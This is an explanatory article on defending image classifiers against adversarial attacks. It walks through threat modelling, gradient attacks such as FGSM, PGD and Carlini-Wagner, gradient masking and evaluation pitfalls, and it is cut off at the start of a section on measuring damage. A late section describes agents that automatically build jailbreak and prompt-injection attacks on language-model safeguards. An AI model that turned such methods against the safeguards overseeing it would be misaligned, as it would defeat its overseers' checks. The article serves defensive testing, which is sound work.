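# Defending machine learning against adversarial attacks: layered countermeasures, noise detection and measuring the damage

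## What adversarial attacks are and the steps of a defence

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail, or reveal information it should keep secret, through the data it learns from or responds to. Machine learning produces programs from examples instead of hand-written rules, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. For example, an attacker can reword a spam message until a filter lets it through, or plant misleading messages in the data the filter will next learn from. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

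Many papers date the field to 2014, when researchers drew wide attention to how a change too faint for a person to see could make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, calls that date a misconception. It traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, fooled simple spam filters with a few well-chosen changes that left the messages readable. Matsumoto and colleagues had already misled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. The older date matters to a defender because the early work came out of computer security, where people expect an opponent to adapt and where much of the method for organising a defence originated.

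A hypothetical service screens 1,000,000 uploaded images a day for prohibited content. Of these, 100 are adversarial examples, which someone has altered on purpose so that the model gets them wrong, usually while they still look normal to a person. If all 100 succeed, the service's overall accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone watching that figure to notice.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

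The model in this service is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns a label, here "allowed" or "prohibited". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written *w*. To train the classifier, the developer collects labelled examples and chooses a loss, a formula that gives a large number when the classifier's output disagrees with the correct label and a small number when it agrees. A training program then searches for values of *w* that keep the total loss low, usually with an extra term that discourages overcomplicated solutions.

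The search uses the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The program moves every parameter a little against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats.

An attacker can run the same calculation in the other direction. Instead of holding the image fixed and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss, the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker's problem is:

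maximise L(x + δ, y; w) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and δ is the perturbation, the attacker's change to the input, which many authors call adversarial noise. The size of that change under some stated distance is ‖δ‖, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the defender assumes the attacker can make.

Faint changes can be enough to fool a classifier because their effects add up. For example, a classifier might take a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and multiply each brightness by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. It then adds up the results and returns "prohibited" if the total is above zero. If a prohibited image scores 12, the attacker can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 2 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by 2. Each change lowers the score by only 0.002, but all 10,000 together lower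 it by 20, to −8, and the image passes. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 2, the score typically moves by about 0.2. Adversarial noise is therefore not noise in the everyday sense, because its effect depends on the direction of each change. Deep networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but close to any one image they often behave enough like one for the gradient to show the attacker which way to change each pixel.

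### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a case that Apruzzese and colleagues found in a commercial phishing detector. The detector looks for fake web pages that trick visitors into giving away information such as passwords. It combines several models that examine an image of the page, and it passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain samples, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the picture rather than computing gradients. Because the sample held only pages the detector was uncertain about, it can't be used to estimate how many others got past the detector outright. The case is still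 a good reason not to assume that real attackers use the same methods as laboratory ones.

Poisoning attacks tamper with training data. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed how to ruin a spam filter this way. They wrote messages that the filter would learn from as examples of spam, and filled them with words that appear in legitimate mail. After training, the filter treated ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam and blocked more genuine messages. Such an attack makes the filter too unreliable to use, whether or not any particular spam message gets through. Other poisoning attacks are narrower. Some change the model's answer for a few chosen inputs, and others plant a backdoor, a pattern that causes a wrong answer whenever it appears in an input.

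Extraction attacks target the secrecy of the model. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and uses them to reconstruct the model or learn something about its design. A competitor might do this to get a free copy, but extraction can also be preparation for evasion, so the categories overlap in practice. Researchers evaded an email protection system made by the company Proofpoint after training a shadow model, their own imitation of the system, which they could study without touching the original. They then applied what they had learned to the real system. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a demonstration, not as an attack by criminals.

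### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A claim such as "the model withstands small perturbations" has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure small. Researchers mostly use three distances. L0 is the number of pixels that the attacker changed, however large each change. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels changed. For the greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, three quite different attacks can have the same L2 distance:

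| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
| A patch of 25 pixels by 40 each | 25 | 200 | 40 |
| One pixel by 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Most viewers would not notice the attack on every pixel, but the patch would show as a small square and the single pixel as a speck. A defence that holds for every perturbation up to 2 in L∞ covers the first of these attacks but gives no guarantee against the patch, the form many physical attacks take. Eykholt and colleagues, for instance, made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. L0 figures for colour images can be misread because each pixel holds three values, and some authors count pixels while others count values.

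None of these distances measures what a person sees. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but may greatly change the pixel values at every sharp edge. On the phishing pages, a cropped or blurred logo can lie far outside any small budget and still deceive a victim. The distances suit other kinds of data even less well. Text has no intermediate values between one word and the next, and a malicious program must still run after the attacker modifies it. Researchers keep the three distances because they are easy to compute, allow fair comparisons and make some mathematical guarantees possible. The budget is a testing convention that attackers have no reason to follow.

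### Reactive and proactive defence

Biggio and Roli's history of image spam shows clearly how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Early spam filters analysed a message's text using fixed rules or trained classifiers. Spammers responded by misspelling words that marked a message as spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an attached image, which text filters could not read.

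Image spam arrived in large volumes in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded quickly. They stored signatures of known spam images, which are short codes calculated from the image file, so that filters could recognise repeats. They also used optical character recognition (OCR) software to extract text from the images, then ran that text through their existing filters. Spammers responded by adding random noise to their images. The noise made each copy different, so the signatures no longer matched, and it broke up the letters enough to confuse the OCR software while people could still read them. Defenders then trained classifiers on low-level visual features of the images instead of the words in them. Image spam has since declined, though it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the classifiers, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

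Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive. The attacker studies the defence and builds an attack to get round it, the designer studies that attack and builds a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. Because the designer builds each countermeasure in response to the last attack, this approach cannot protect against attacks nobody has seen yet. In a proactive defence, the designer takes the attacker's role first, identifying the threats that matter for the system, simulating the corresponding attacks and devising countermeasures where the results show they are needed. The designer repeats these steps before deploying the system.

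A proactive designer could probably have foreseen that spammers would add noise to image spam to defeat OCR. The noisy images resembled CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites were already using to keep out automated programs. CAPTCHAs work because people can read them and OCR software cannot, so a designer who had asked how a spammer might defeat OCR before relying on it would have found the answer there. The original move from text to pictures was harder to foresee. Proactive defence covers only the attacks the designer imagines. A team that had simulated only gradient attacks, for example, would have missed the cropped and blurred phishing pages. Defenders therefore still need to work reactively, studying real incidents if only to correct the attacks they simulate.

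### The six-item list and the meanings of "multi-step"

Popular summaries often reduce this tradition to a "multi-step" approach with six items: threat modelling, attack simulation, impact evaluation, countermeasure design, noise detection and information laundering. The first four come from the proactive cycle. In the image-screening service, threat modelling means writing down who would want a prohibited image to pass, what they know and what they can change. The team then makes prohibited images designed to pass, counts how many do, assesses the resulting harm, and uses these findings to decide whether and how to change the system.

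Noise detection and information laundering are particular countermeasures rather than steps, two of the many that a team might choose at the design stage. Noise detection addresses evasion by looking for signs of adversarial perturbation in an incoming image. Information laundering makes extraction harder by altering or withholding part of what the model's answers reveal. Anyone who reads the six items as a sequence will conclude that every defence ends with these two measures, even if the earlier steps gave no reason to use them. The list also omits any specific countermeasure to poisoning, such as screening the training data, and the instruction to repeat the cycle.

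The word "multi-step" adds to the confusion, because it can mean three unrelated things:

- A process in steps is an order of work for the defenders, such as the cycle just described.
- A layered defence is a set of defences active at the same time. The image service might run a hardened classifier, a detector and a limit on queries together.
- A multi-step attack is one that reaches its result through many small moves. Projected gradient descent, a standard test attack, nudges the pixels along the gradient over and over and pulls the image back inside the budget after each nudge.

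Following the defence process is separate from layering defences. A team can follow the whole process and end up with a single defence, or stack five defences without ever simulating an attack. "Multi-step adversarial training", a common phrase in research papers, means training a model on examples that a multi-step attack produced. "Multi-step" here describes the attack, not the defence process or the layers.

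### What official guidance covers

NIST published the first draft of a common vocabulary for the field in 2019, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). It released a later edition as voluntary guidelines in January 2024, and the version by Vassilev and colleagues followed in March 2025. The 2025 version classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and counts extraction as a privacy attack. For generative systems, which produce text or images, it adds attacks through prompts, which may come from the user or from a third party who hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The taxonomy does not recommend how much risk an organisation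 should accept.

Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about the strength of existing defences. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Those defences have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. Three families have held up better: training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, taking the most likely prediction over many noisy copies of an input, and formally verifying a network's behaviour. All three require extra computation and involve some trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

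On November 9, NIST released a draft successor to the 2025 edition, which is open for comment until December 18, 2026. In the accompanying bulletin, NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems and the corresponding mitigations. An agent here is software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model selects, for example in a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. The 2025 edition had a short section on agents and described research on their security as still at an early stage, whereas the draft has a separate index of attacks on them. The new focus reflects the greater risk, since a manipulated agent may run code or send private data to a stranger, while a manipulated classifier returns a wrong label. Like the earlier edition, the bulletin describes the defences modestly, as methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks.

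Vassilev, lead author of the 2025 taxonomy, has since given a mathematical reason for that modesty in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. He proved that no finite set of guardrails, the filters, training measures and checks that keep an AI system from prohibited behaviour, withstands every adversarial prompt. The theorem establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find one or how much effort the search would take. It also does not rule out narrower guarantees, such as a proof that no change to a particular image within a stated distance will alter its label.

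The practical advice that NIST drew from the proof in June 2026 extends the proactive cycle beyond deployment. NIST advises teams to keep searching for prompts that break their own system, update the guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

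## Stating the threat model and simulating the attack

A simulated attack can only test a precise claim, so a defender first writes a threat model. Biggio and Roli divide this model into three parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. They express each part as a term in a mathematical problem, which a computer can then try to solve in the attacker's place.

### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

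A threat model describes the attacker's goal, starting with the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something past the system without disrupting normal use. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information about the model, its data or its users. The threat model also states whether the attack is aimed at particular inputs or at any input, and whether the error must be specific (one chosen wrong label) or generic (any wrong label). Many papers call an attack "targeted" when it seeks a specific error, whereas Biggio and Roli reserve the word for an attack on particular inputs or users.

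Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X is the set of features, or measurements the model takes from an input (usually pixel values for an image), f is the learning algorithm, and w is the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four can mount a white-box attack. A hat over a symbol marks a stand-in. For example, someone who can't get the training data might collect similar images, D̂, and train on them to obtain estimated parameters, ŵ. In a black-box attack, all four symbols have hats. Even then, anyone who uploads a picture to a screening service knows that its model was trained on pictures, and roughly which ones it should catch.

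The permitted changes, Φ(x), are all the altered versions of an input x that the attacker could submit, and they depend on the application. For example, someone who wants to get a malicious program past a detector can add instructions that never run, but can't delete the ones that do the damage. If the detector counts instructions, Φ(x) contains only programs whose counts have stayed the same or gone up.

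The team behind the hypothetical image-screening service might fill in its threat model like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Integrity: a prohibited image passes while the service works normally for everyone else |
| Inputs and error | The attacker's own prohibited images, labelled "allowed" |
| Training data (D) | Secret, but similar images are easy to collect |
| Features (X) | Pixel values, after a resizing step whose details are secret |
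| Algorithm (f) | A neural network, probably adapted from a public one |
| Parameters (w) | Secret |
| Feedback | "Allowed" or "prohibited" without a score, for up to 50 uploads per account per day |
| Permitted changes (Φ) | Either a change of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 to any pixel value, or cropping, blurring and stickers over at most 5% of the picture. A person must still recognise the content |

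With only two labels, a specific error and a generic error are the same. They would differ if the service replaced "prohibited" with separate labels for violence, weapons and so on. An attack that changed "violence" to "weapons" would then count as a success in a test for generic errors, although the service would still block the picture. The team has to decide which errors count as successful attacks before it starts counting them.

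A threat model also determines which attacks can refute a claim about a defence. If the team claims that its classifier withstands changes of up to 8 levels, an attack that repaints half the picture does not disprove the claim. For this reason, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they kept to the budget in each defence's own paper.

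Each threat model covers one kind of attacker. A competitor who wants to copy the classifier, or a group that plants bad examples in its training data, has a different goal and means, so the team would write a separate threat model for each.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Given θ and Φ, the best attack is the x′ in Φ(x) that maximises A(x′, θ), where A measures how well the altered input serves the attacker's goal. For evasion with a generic error, Biggio and Roli fill this in as:

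maximise max_{l≠k} f_l(x′) − f_k(x′) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

Here k is the correct label and f_l(x′) is the model's score for label l. The expression is the lead of the strongest wrong label over the correct one, so the attack succeeds once it rises above zero. The first constraint keeps the distance d between the original and altered images within a budget, also written ε. The second sets a lowest and highest value for each pixel, which keeps the image valid and can also freeze part of it. To simulate a sticker, the team sets both limits to the original value everywhere outside the sticker, so the attack can change only the pixels inside. To cause a specific error, the attacker maximises the lead of the chosen label instead.

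The attacker looks for the most damaging input within a budget rather than the smallest change that works. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. The idea comes from early research that used tiny changes to study how unstable networks are. Someone posting a prohibited picture wants it to pass reliably, so they have no reason to use less than the full budget. Repeating the attack at larger and larger budgets gives a security evaluation curve, a plot of the model's performance against attack strength.

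### A linear example and the one-step attack

The formulas that follow divide brightness by 255, so each value runs from 0 to 1. A very small classifier with three features shows what the solution looks like:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5

A linear classifier returns "prohibited" when its score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5, is above zero. The input (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) scores 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier blocks it. An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε can reduce the score most by lowering x₁ and x₃, whose weights are positive, and raising x₂, whose weight is negative. The score then falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. The label flips when 3.5ε reaches 0.4, at ε ≈ 0.114. With ε = 0.12, the input becomes (0.28, 0.32, 0.48), the score is −0.02 and the classifier lets it through.

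The best attack on a given classifier depends on Φ. If the attacker may change only one feature, the smallest change that succeeds is to lower x₁ by slightly more than 0.2.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this reasoning into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; w))

As before, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its slope for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. The steepness can be discarded because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing a pixel by the full ε helps the attack even if its slope is gentle. For a linear classifier, the method gives the exact optimum, matching the hand calculation. For a deep network, it treats the loss as linear within ε of x, which may not be accurate.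 On altered images of handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a simple linear-style classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed how small changes add up: if an input has n features and the average size of a weight is m, changing every feature by ε can move the score by εmn. The three-feature classifier has an average weight of about 1.17, and flipping its label takes a change of about 29 brightness levels per feature. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier for such photographs has an average weight of only 0.02, nearly 60 times smaller, and gives a picture the same score of 0.4. The score can fall by 61.4ε, so the label flips just above ε = 0.0065, which is less than two brightness levels. The allowed change per pixel stays the same as the number of pixels grows, so an attacker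 can move the score much further on high-resolution inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether this argument carries over to deep networks. Many networks divide the input space into regions and behave as an exactly linear function inside each one. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target label's score changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true if the path has many slight bends and still runs nearly straight overall.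 When simulating an attack, the gradient at the starting image is therefore useful but becomes less reliable with distance, so it helps to recompute it along the way.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made repeated recomputation the standard test. Their projected gradient descent (PGD) applies this update again and again:

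x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y; w)))

The image after t steps is x_t, and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. The projection Π brings the image back within the budget. Under L∞, this just means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and then to between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.12 and α = 0.05, the first two steps on the three-feature classifier move the input to (0.35, 0.25, 0.55) and then to (0.30, 0.30, 0.50), where the score is 0.05. A third step would take it to (0.25, 0.35, 0.45), but that would bring the total change per feature to 0.15, which exceeds ε. The projection therefore pulls it back to (0.28, 0.32, 0.48), the same point the one-step method reached. Iteration has no advantage on a linear model, where the gradient is constant, but on a nonlinear model it lets the attack update its direction as the gradient changes.

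A search of this kind can stop at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one is nearby. PGD therefore starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful testers restart it many times. For a few images, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points. The searches ended at clearly different points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence supports this for the networks they examined, which had informative gradients, but other researchers soon built defences with uninformative ones.

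### The Carlini-Wagner objective

PGD answers the question of how many prohibited images get through at 8 brightness levels. A team may also want to know how little change is enough, which is the problem that Carlini and Wagner addressed. Their attack for the L2 distance is:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′) over v, where x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t, −κ)

- ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared L2 distance, so the search prefers small changes.
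- Z(x′)_i is the network's raw score for label i, before it converts scores into probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. This f, unrelated to the learning algorithm in θ, measures how far t lags behind its strongest rival.
- κ (kappa) sets how decisive the error must be. With κ = 0 the search gains nothing more from f once t draws level. A larger κ makes it continue until t leads by that margin.
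- c balances the two aims. If it is too small the image barely moves, and if it is too large the search rushes to change the label and ignores the distance. Carlini and Wagner try 20 values by repeated halving of the range, looking for the smallest c that succeeds.
- The function tanh always returns a number between −1 and 1. Searching over v instead of the pixels themselves therefore guarantees valid brightness values, with no clipping to disturb the search.

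An image file stores brightness levels as whole numbers, so saving an attacked image rounds its pixel values, which can undo a very faint attack. Carlini and Wagner round the values before they count an attack as successful. The screening team should do the same, because an attacker has to upload a file.

They developed the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. Among the seven versions of the objective f that they compared, the best needed changes about a third the size of those the worst needed. The worst was based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the objective that earlier papers had most often suggested. A defence can look strong because the tester chose a poor objective.

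### AutoAttack and other standard suites

This kind of mistake is more likely when an evaluation depends on the tester's choices. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed PGD's failures particularly on its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the right label, the slope of this loss is so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 would produce this effect without changing any of its predicted labels.

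Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that the tester does not adjust:

- An automatic version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step of 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same algorithm with a loss that divides the correct label's lead by the gap between other scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 then makes no difference. It aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
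- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each get 300 of 1,000 prohibited test images past the service, and 200 of these are the same images, the combined count is 400, which is 100 more than for either attack alone.

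Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models from recent papers and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Their figure was lower than the published one in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. One model was 89% accurate against the first attack and 0% accurate against the second, which is a good reason never to rely on a single test.

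AutoAttack makes results comparable, but its fixed settings can't suit every defence, and Croce and Hein themselves propose it as a minimal test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known figure for its accuracy, which may come from a different attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). Some applications also need changes to the suite. The special loss uses the third- and fourth-highest scores, which a service with two labels doesn't have, so its team would have to substitute the plain lead and check that the gradient hasn't vanished.

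### Simulating an attacker who lacks the model

The screening service keeps its parameters secret, so real attackers must work without them. One way is to query the service repeatedly. If it returns scores, an attacker can use random search, as Square Attack does, which needs no gradient. If it returns only a label, an attacker can start from an image that already passes and gradually move it towards the prohibited one, keeping only the changes that still pass.

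At 50 uploads per account per day, the 5,000 queries needed to attack a single image would take one account 100 days, or 100 accounts one day. Square Attack uses scores, which the service withholds, so an attacker who sees only labels would probably need more queries. The attack is feasible for a group with many accounts, though slow for one person.

The other way is to build a substitute, like the shadow model in the Proofpoint case. The attacker trains it on similar images, runs PGD against it and uploads the results. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, a property called transferability. Biggio and Roli trace the first experiments on transferability to their own 2013 work. A larger κ helps because an image that fools the substitute by a wide margin is more likely to fool a slightly different model. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence images from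 an ordinary network to fool a distilled one.

To simulate this attacker, the team trains a substitute model using only public images and counts how many attacks built on it also fool the real service. A low count may mean that the service is robust, or that the substitute was a bad copy that a more patient attacker would improve. Because the team owns the real model, it can always run a white-box test to find out which.

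### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Suppose the team now re-saves every upload as a compressed JPEG before classifying it, hoping to remove faint noise. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD stalls. A tester in a hurry might attack the classifier without the compression step, add compression afterwards and report that most attacks fail. This tests an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a published evaluation with exactly this flaw.

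An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind. If the defence compresses images, the attacker can use a method from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the real compression when computing the classifier's output, but treats the image as unchanged by compression when computing the gradient. Compressed pictures look much like their originals, so the approximate gradient is accurate enough to guide the search, though the search may need more steps. If the service instead resized each picture by a random amount, the attacker would average the gradient over many random sizes and look for a change that works for most of them.

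By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included some adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvents 13 defences and shows why such tests had missed their weaknesses. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They read each paper and its code, guessed which component the defence depended on, and wrote a loss that accounted for it. They then ran an ordinary search and revised the guess if it failed. When a defence includes a detector, the attack must likewise fool the detector and the classifier together.

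A defender has to argue that no attack will work, and a single successful attack refutes that claim. The best person to attack a defence is therefore someone with no stake in its success. A team that can't hire such a person should at least give the task to a colleague who didn't build the defence.

### Signs that the simulation has failed

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is broken. Gradient masking is the most common way to confuse the two: the defence hides the direction of search while the weakness remains. Among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, all from a single 2018 machine-learning conference, seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. They listed five signs that something is wrong:

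- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. With no limit, it could replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

In one example from Croce and Hein's results, a defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the input make the output jump. The defence's paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The best of the three white-box attacks in AutoAttack lowered this to 32%, while another, FAB, did not fool the model on any input. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20%, and the full suite lowered it to 18.5%.

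Researchers then began to assume that a defence with none of the five signs must be sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is wrong, because some defences that add random noise mask their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

Pintor and colleagues automated much of the diagnosis by watching the attack while it runs. They measure six things, each with its own repair:

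| What the program observes | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | Part of the model has no usable slope | Approximate that part when computing the gradient |
| The loss varies by 10% or more under minute random changes to the input | Randomness or noisy gradients | Average over many samples |
| The final image fails, but an earlier one in the search succeeded | A bug in the attack program | Return the best image, not the last |
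| The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps | The search stopped too soon | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack fools the stand-in but not the full system | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every component in the attack |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails | The search is stuck on flat ground | Change the loss |

The third fault is easy to overlook because nothing in the output looks unusual. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD programs of four widely used software libraries. AutoAttack had a related flaw. If it found no adversarial example against the model it was searching on, it returned the original image, which made tests of transfer to another model meaningless. The fourth fault can be easy to see once someone looks for it. Two published defences, for example, had been tested with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Repairing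 the last two faults still requires thought about the particular defence. If none of the six alarms goes off, the known faults are absent, but a better attack may still exist.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own analysis. AI agents have since begun to do that analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 51 real implementations of image defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the model. A defence counts as broken if the model's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its normal level.

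The researchers' own agent followed the steps a human expert would take. It first got the defended model to run on an image, then made the whole calculation differentiable so that it had gradients, then tried the one-step attack to check that the gradient was useful, and finally extended this to PGD. Early agents mostly got stuck in the first two steps because of messy research code and outdated software libraries. One agent, faced with a step that had no gradient, made one up using the sum of the pixel values, which gave no useful search direction. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents did not find the fix.

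In the July 2025 conference version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues reported that their best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better read as a starting point than as a limit. The gap between the two sets also means that a test made of simplified exercises is a poor guide to how well agents attack real code.

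Work in 2026 moved from applying known attacks to inventing new ones, mostly against the safeguards of language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing white-box attacks, their past results and a program that scored new attacks under a fixed compute limit. The agents proposed an algorithm, implemented it, read the score and tried again. The resulting attacks beat more than 30 published methods at jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its safeguards forbid) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads). *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum test for a defence.

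For prompt injection, *AutoDojo* (2026) compared fixed, hand-written attacks with automated ones that adapt to the defence. Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of them. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, tried the AutoDojo method on a different model and found little improvement over the original attacks. It left that setting out of its adaptive tests, on the grounds that such a weak attack does not test a defence. A low success rate for an automated attack, like a stalled gradient search, may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

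Attack agents do not replace human judgement, but they make frequent testing affordable for a small team. In the first AutoAdvExBench experiments, an attempt on one defence cost about $0.50 to $4 in model fees. The screening team can run such an agent against every new version of its classifier and save its experts for the defences that survive.

### Would a real attacker do any of this?

A practical objection to all these methods is that real attackers can do without gradients, as those behind the cropped and blurred phishing pages did. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with adversarial examples differ from the exploits common on the internet. A team with limited time might reasonably prefer to study what people actually upload.

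A detector can seem robust because the simulated attack was too weak. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion they could think of. It worked on only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the detector's complex, non-linear design. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one. Once Biggio and colleagues had developed an attack that followed the gradient, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

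Keeping a model secret also gives little reason to assume that attackers will stick to crude methods. Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption both conservative and realistic, because an attacker with query access can train a substitute model and attack that. With AI agents, even people who could never derive a gradient can ask a program to do it. It is unknown how many criminals will bother while cropping still works, and the laboratory results don't settle the question.

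The objection is stronger when it concerns Φ. Biggio and Roli treat white-box tests as an upper limit on the damage, but the limit holds only for changes that the threat model permits, and only if the simulated attack works properly. Running more PGD will not reveal that a cropped picture gets through. The team should therefore base Φ on real incidents and make the search within it as strong as it can. If moderators find that 90 of the day's 100 adversarial uploads are crops, the team should simulate and fix crops first. It should still not describe the service as robust to faint noise until a white-box, adaptive attack has failed to break it.

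## Measuring the damage to predictions

A simulated attack produces a set of altered images and a record of which ones the classifier got wrong. Summarising that record as a single number requires several choices, each of which can make the same defence look stronger or weaker.

### Three basic measures

Take *n* test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and let f(x) stand for the label that the classifier returns. Then:

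clean accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

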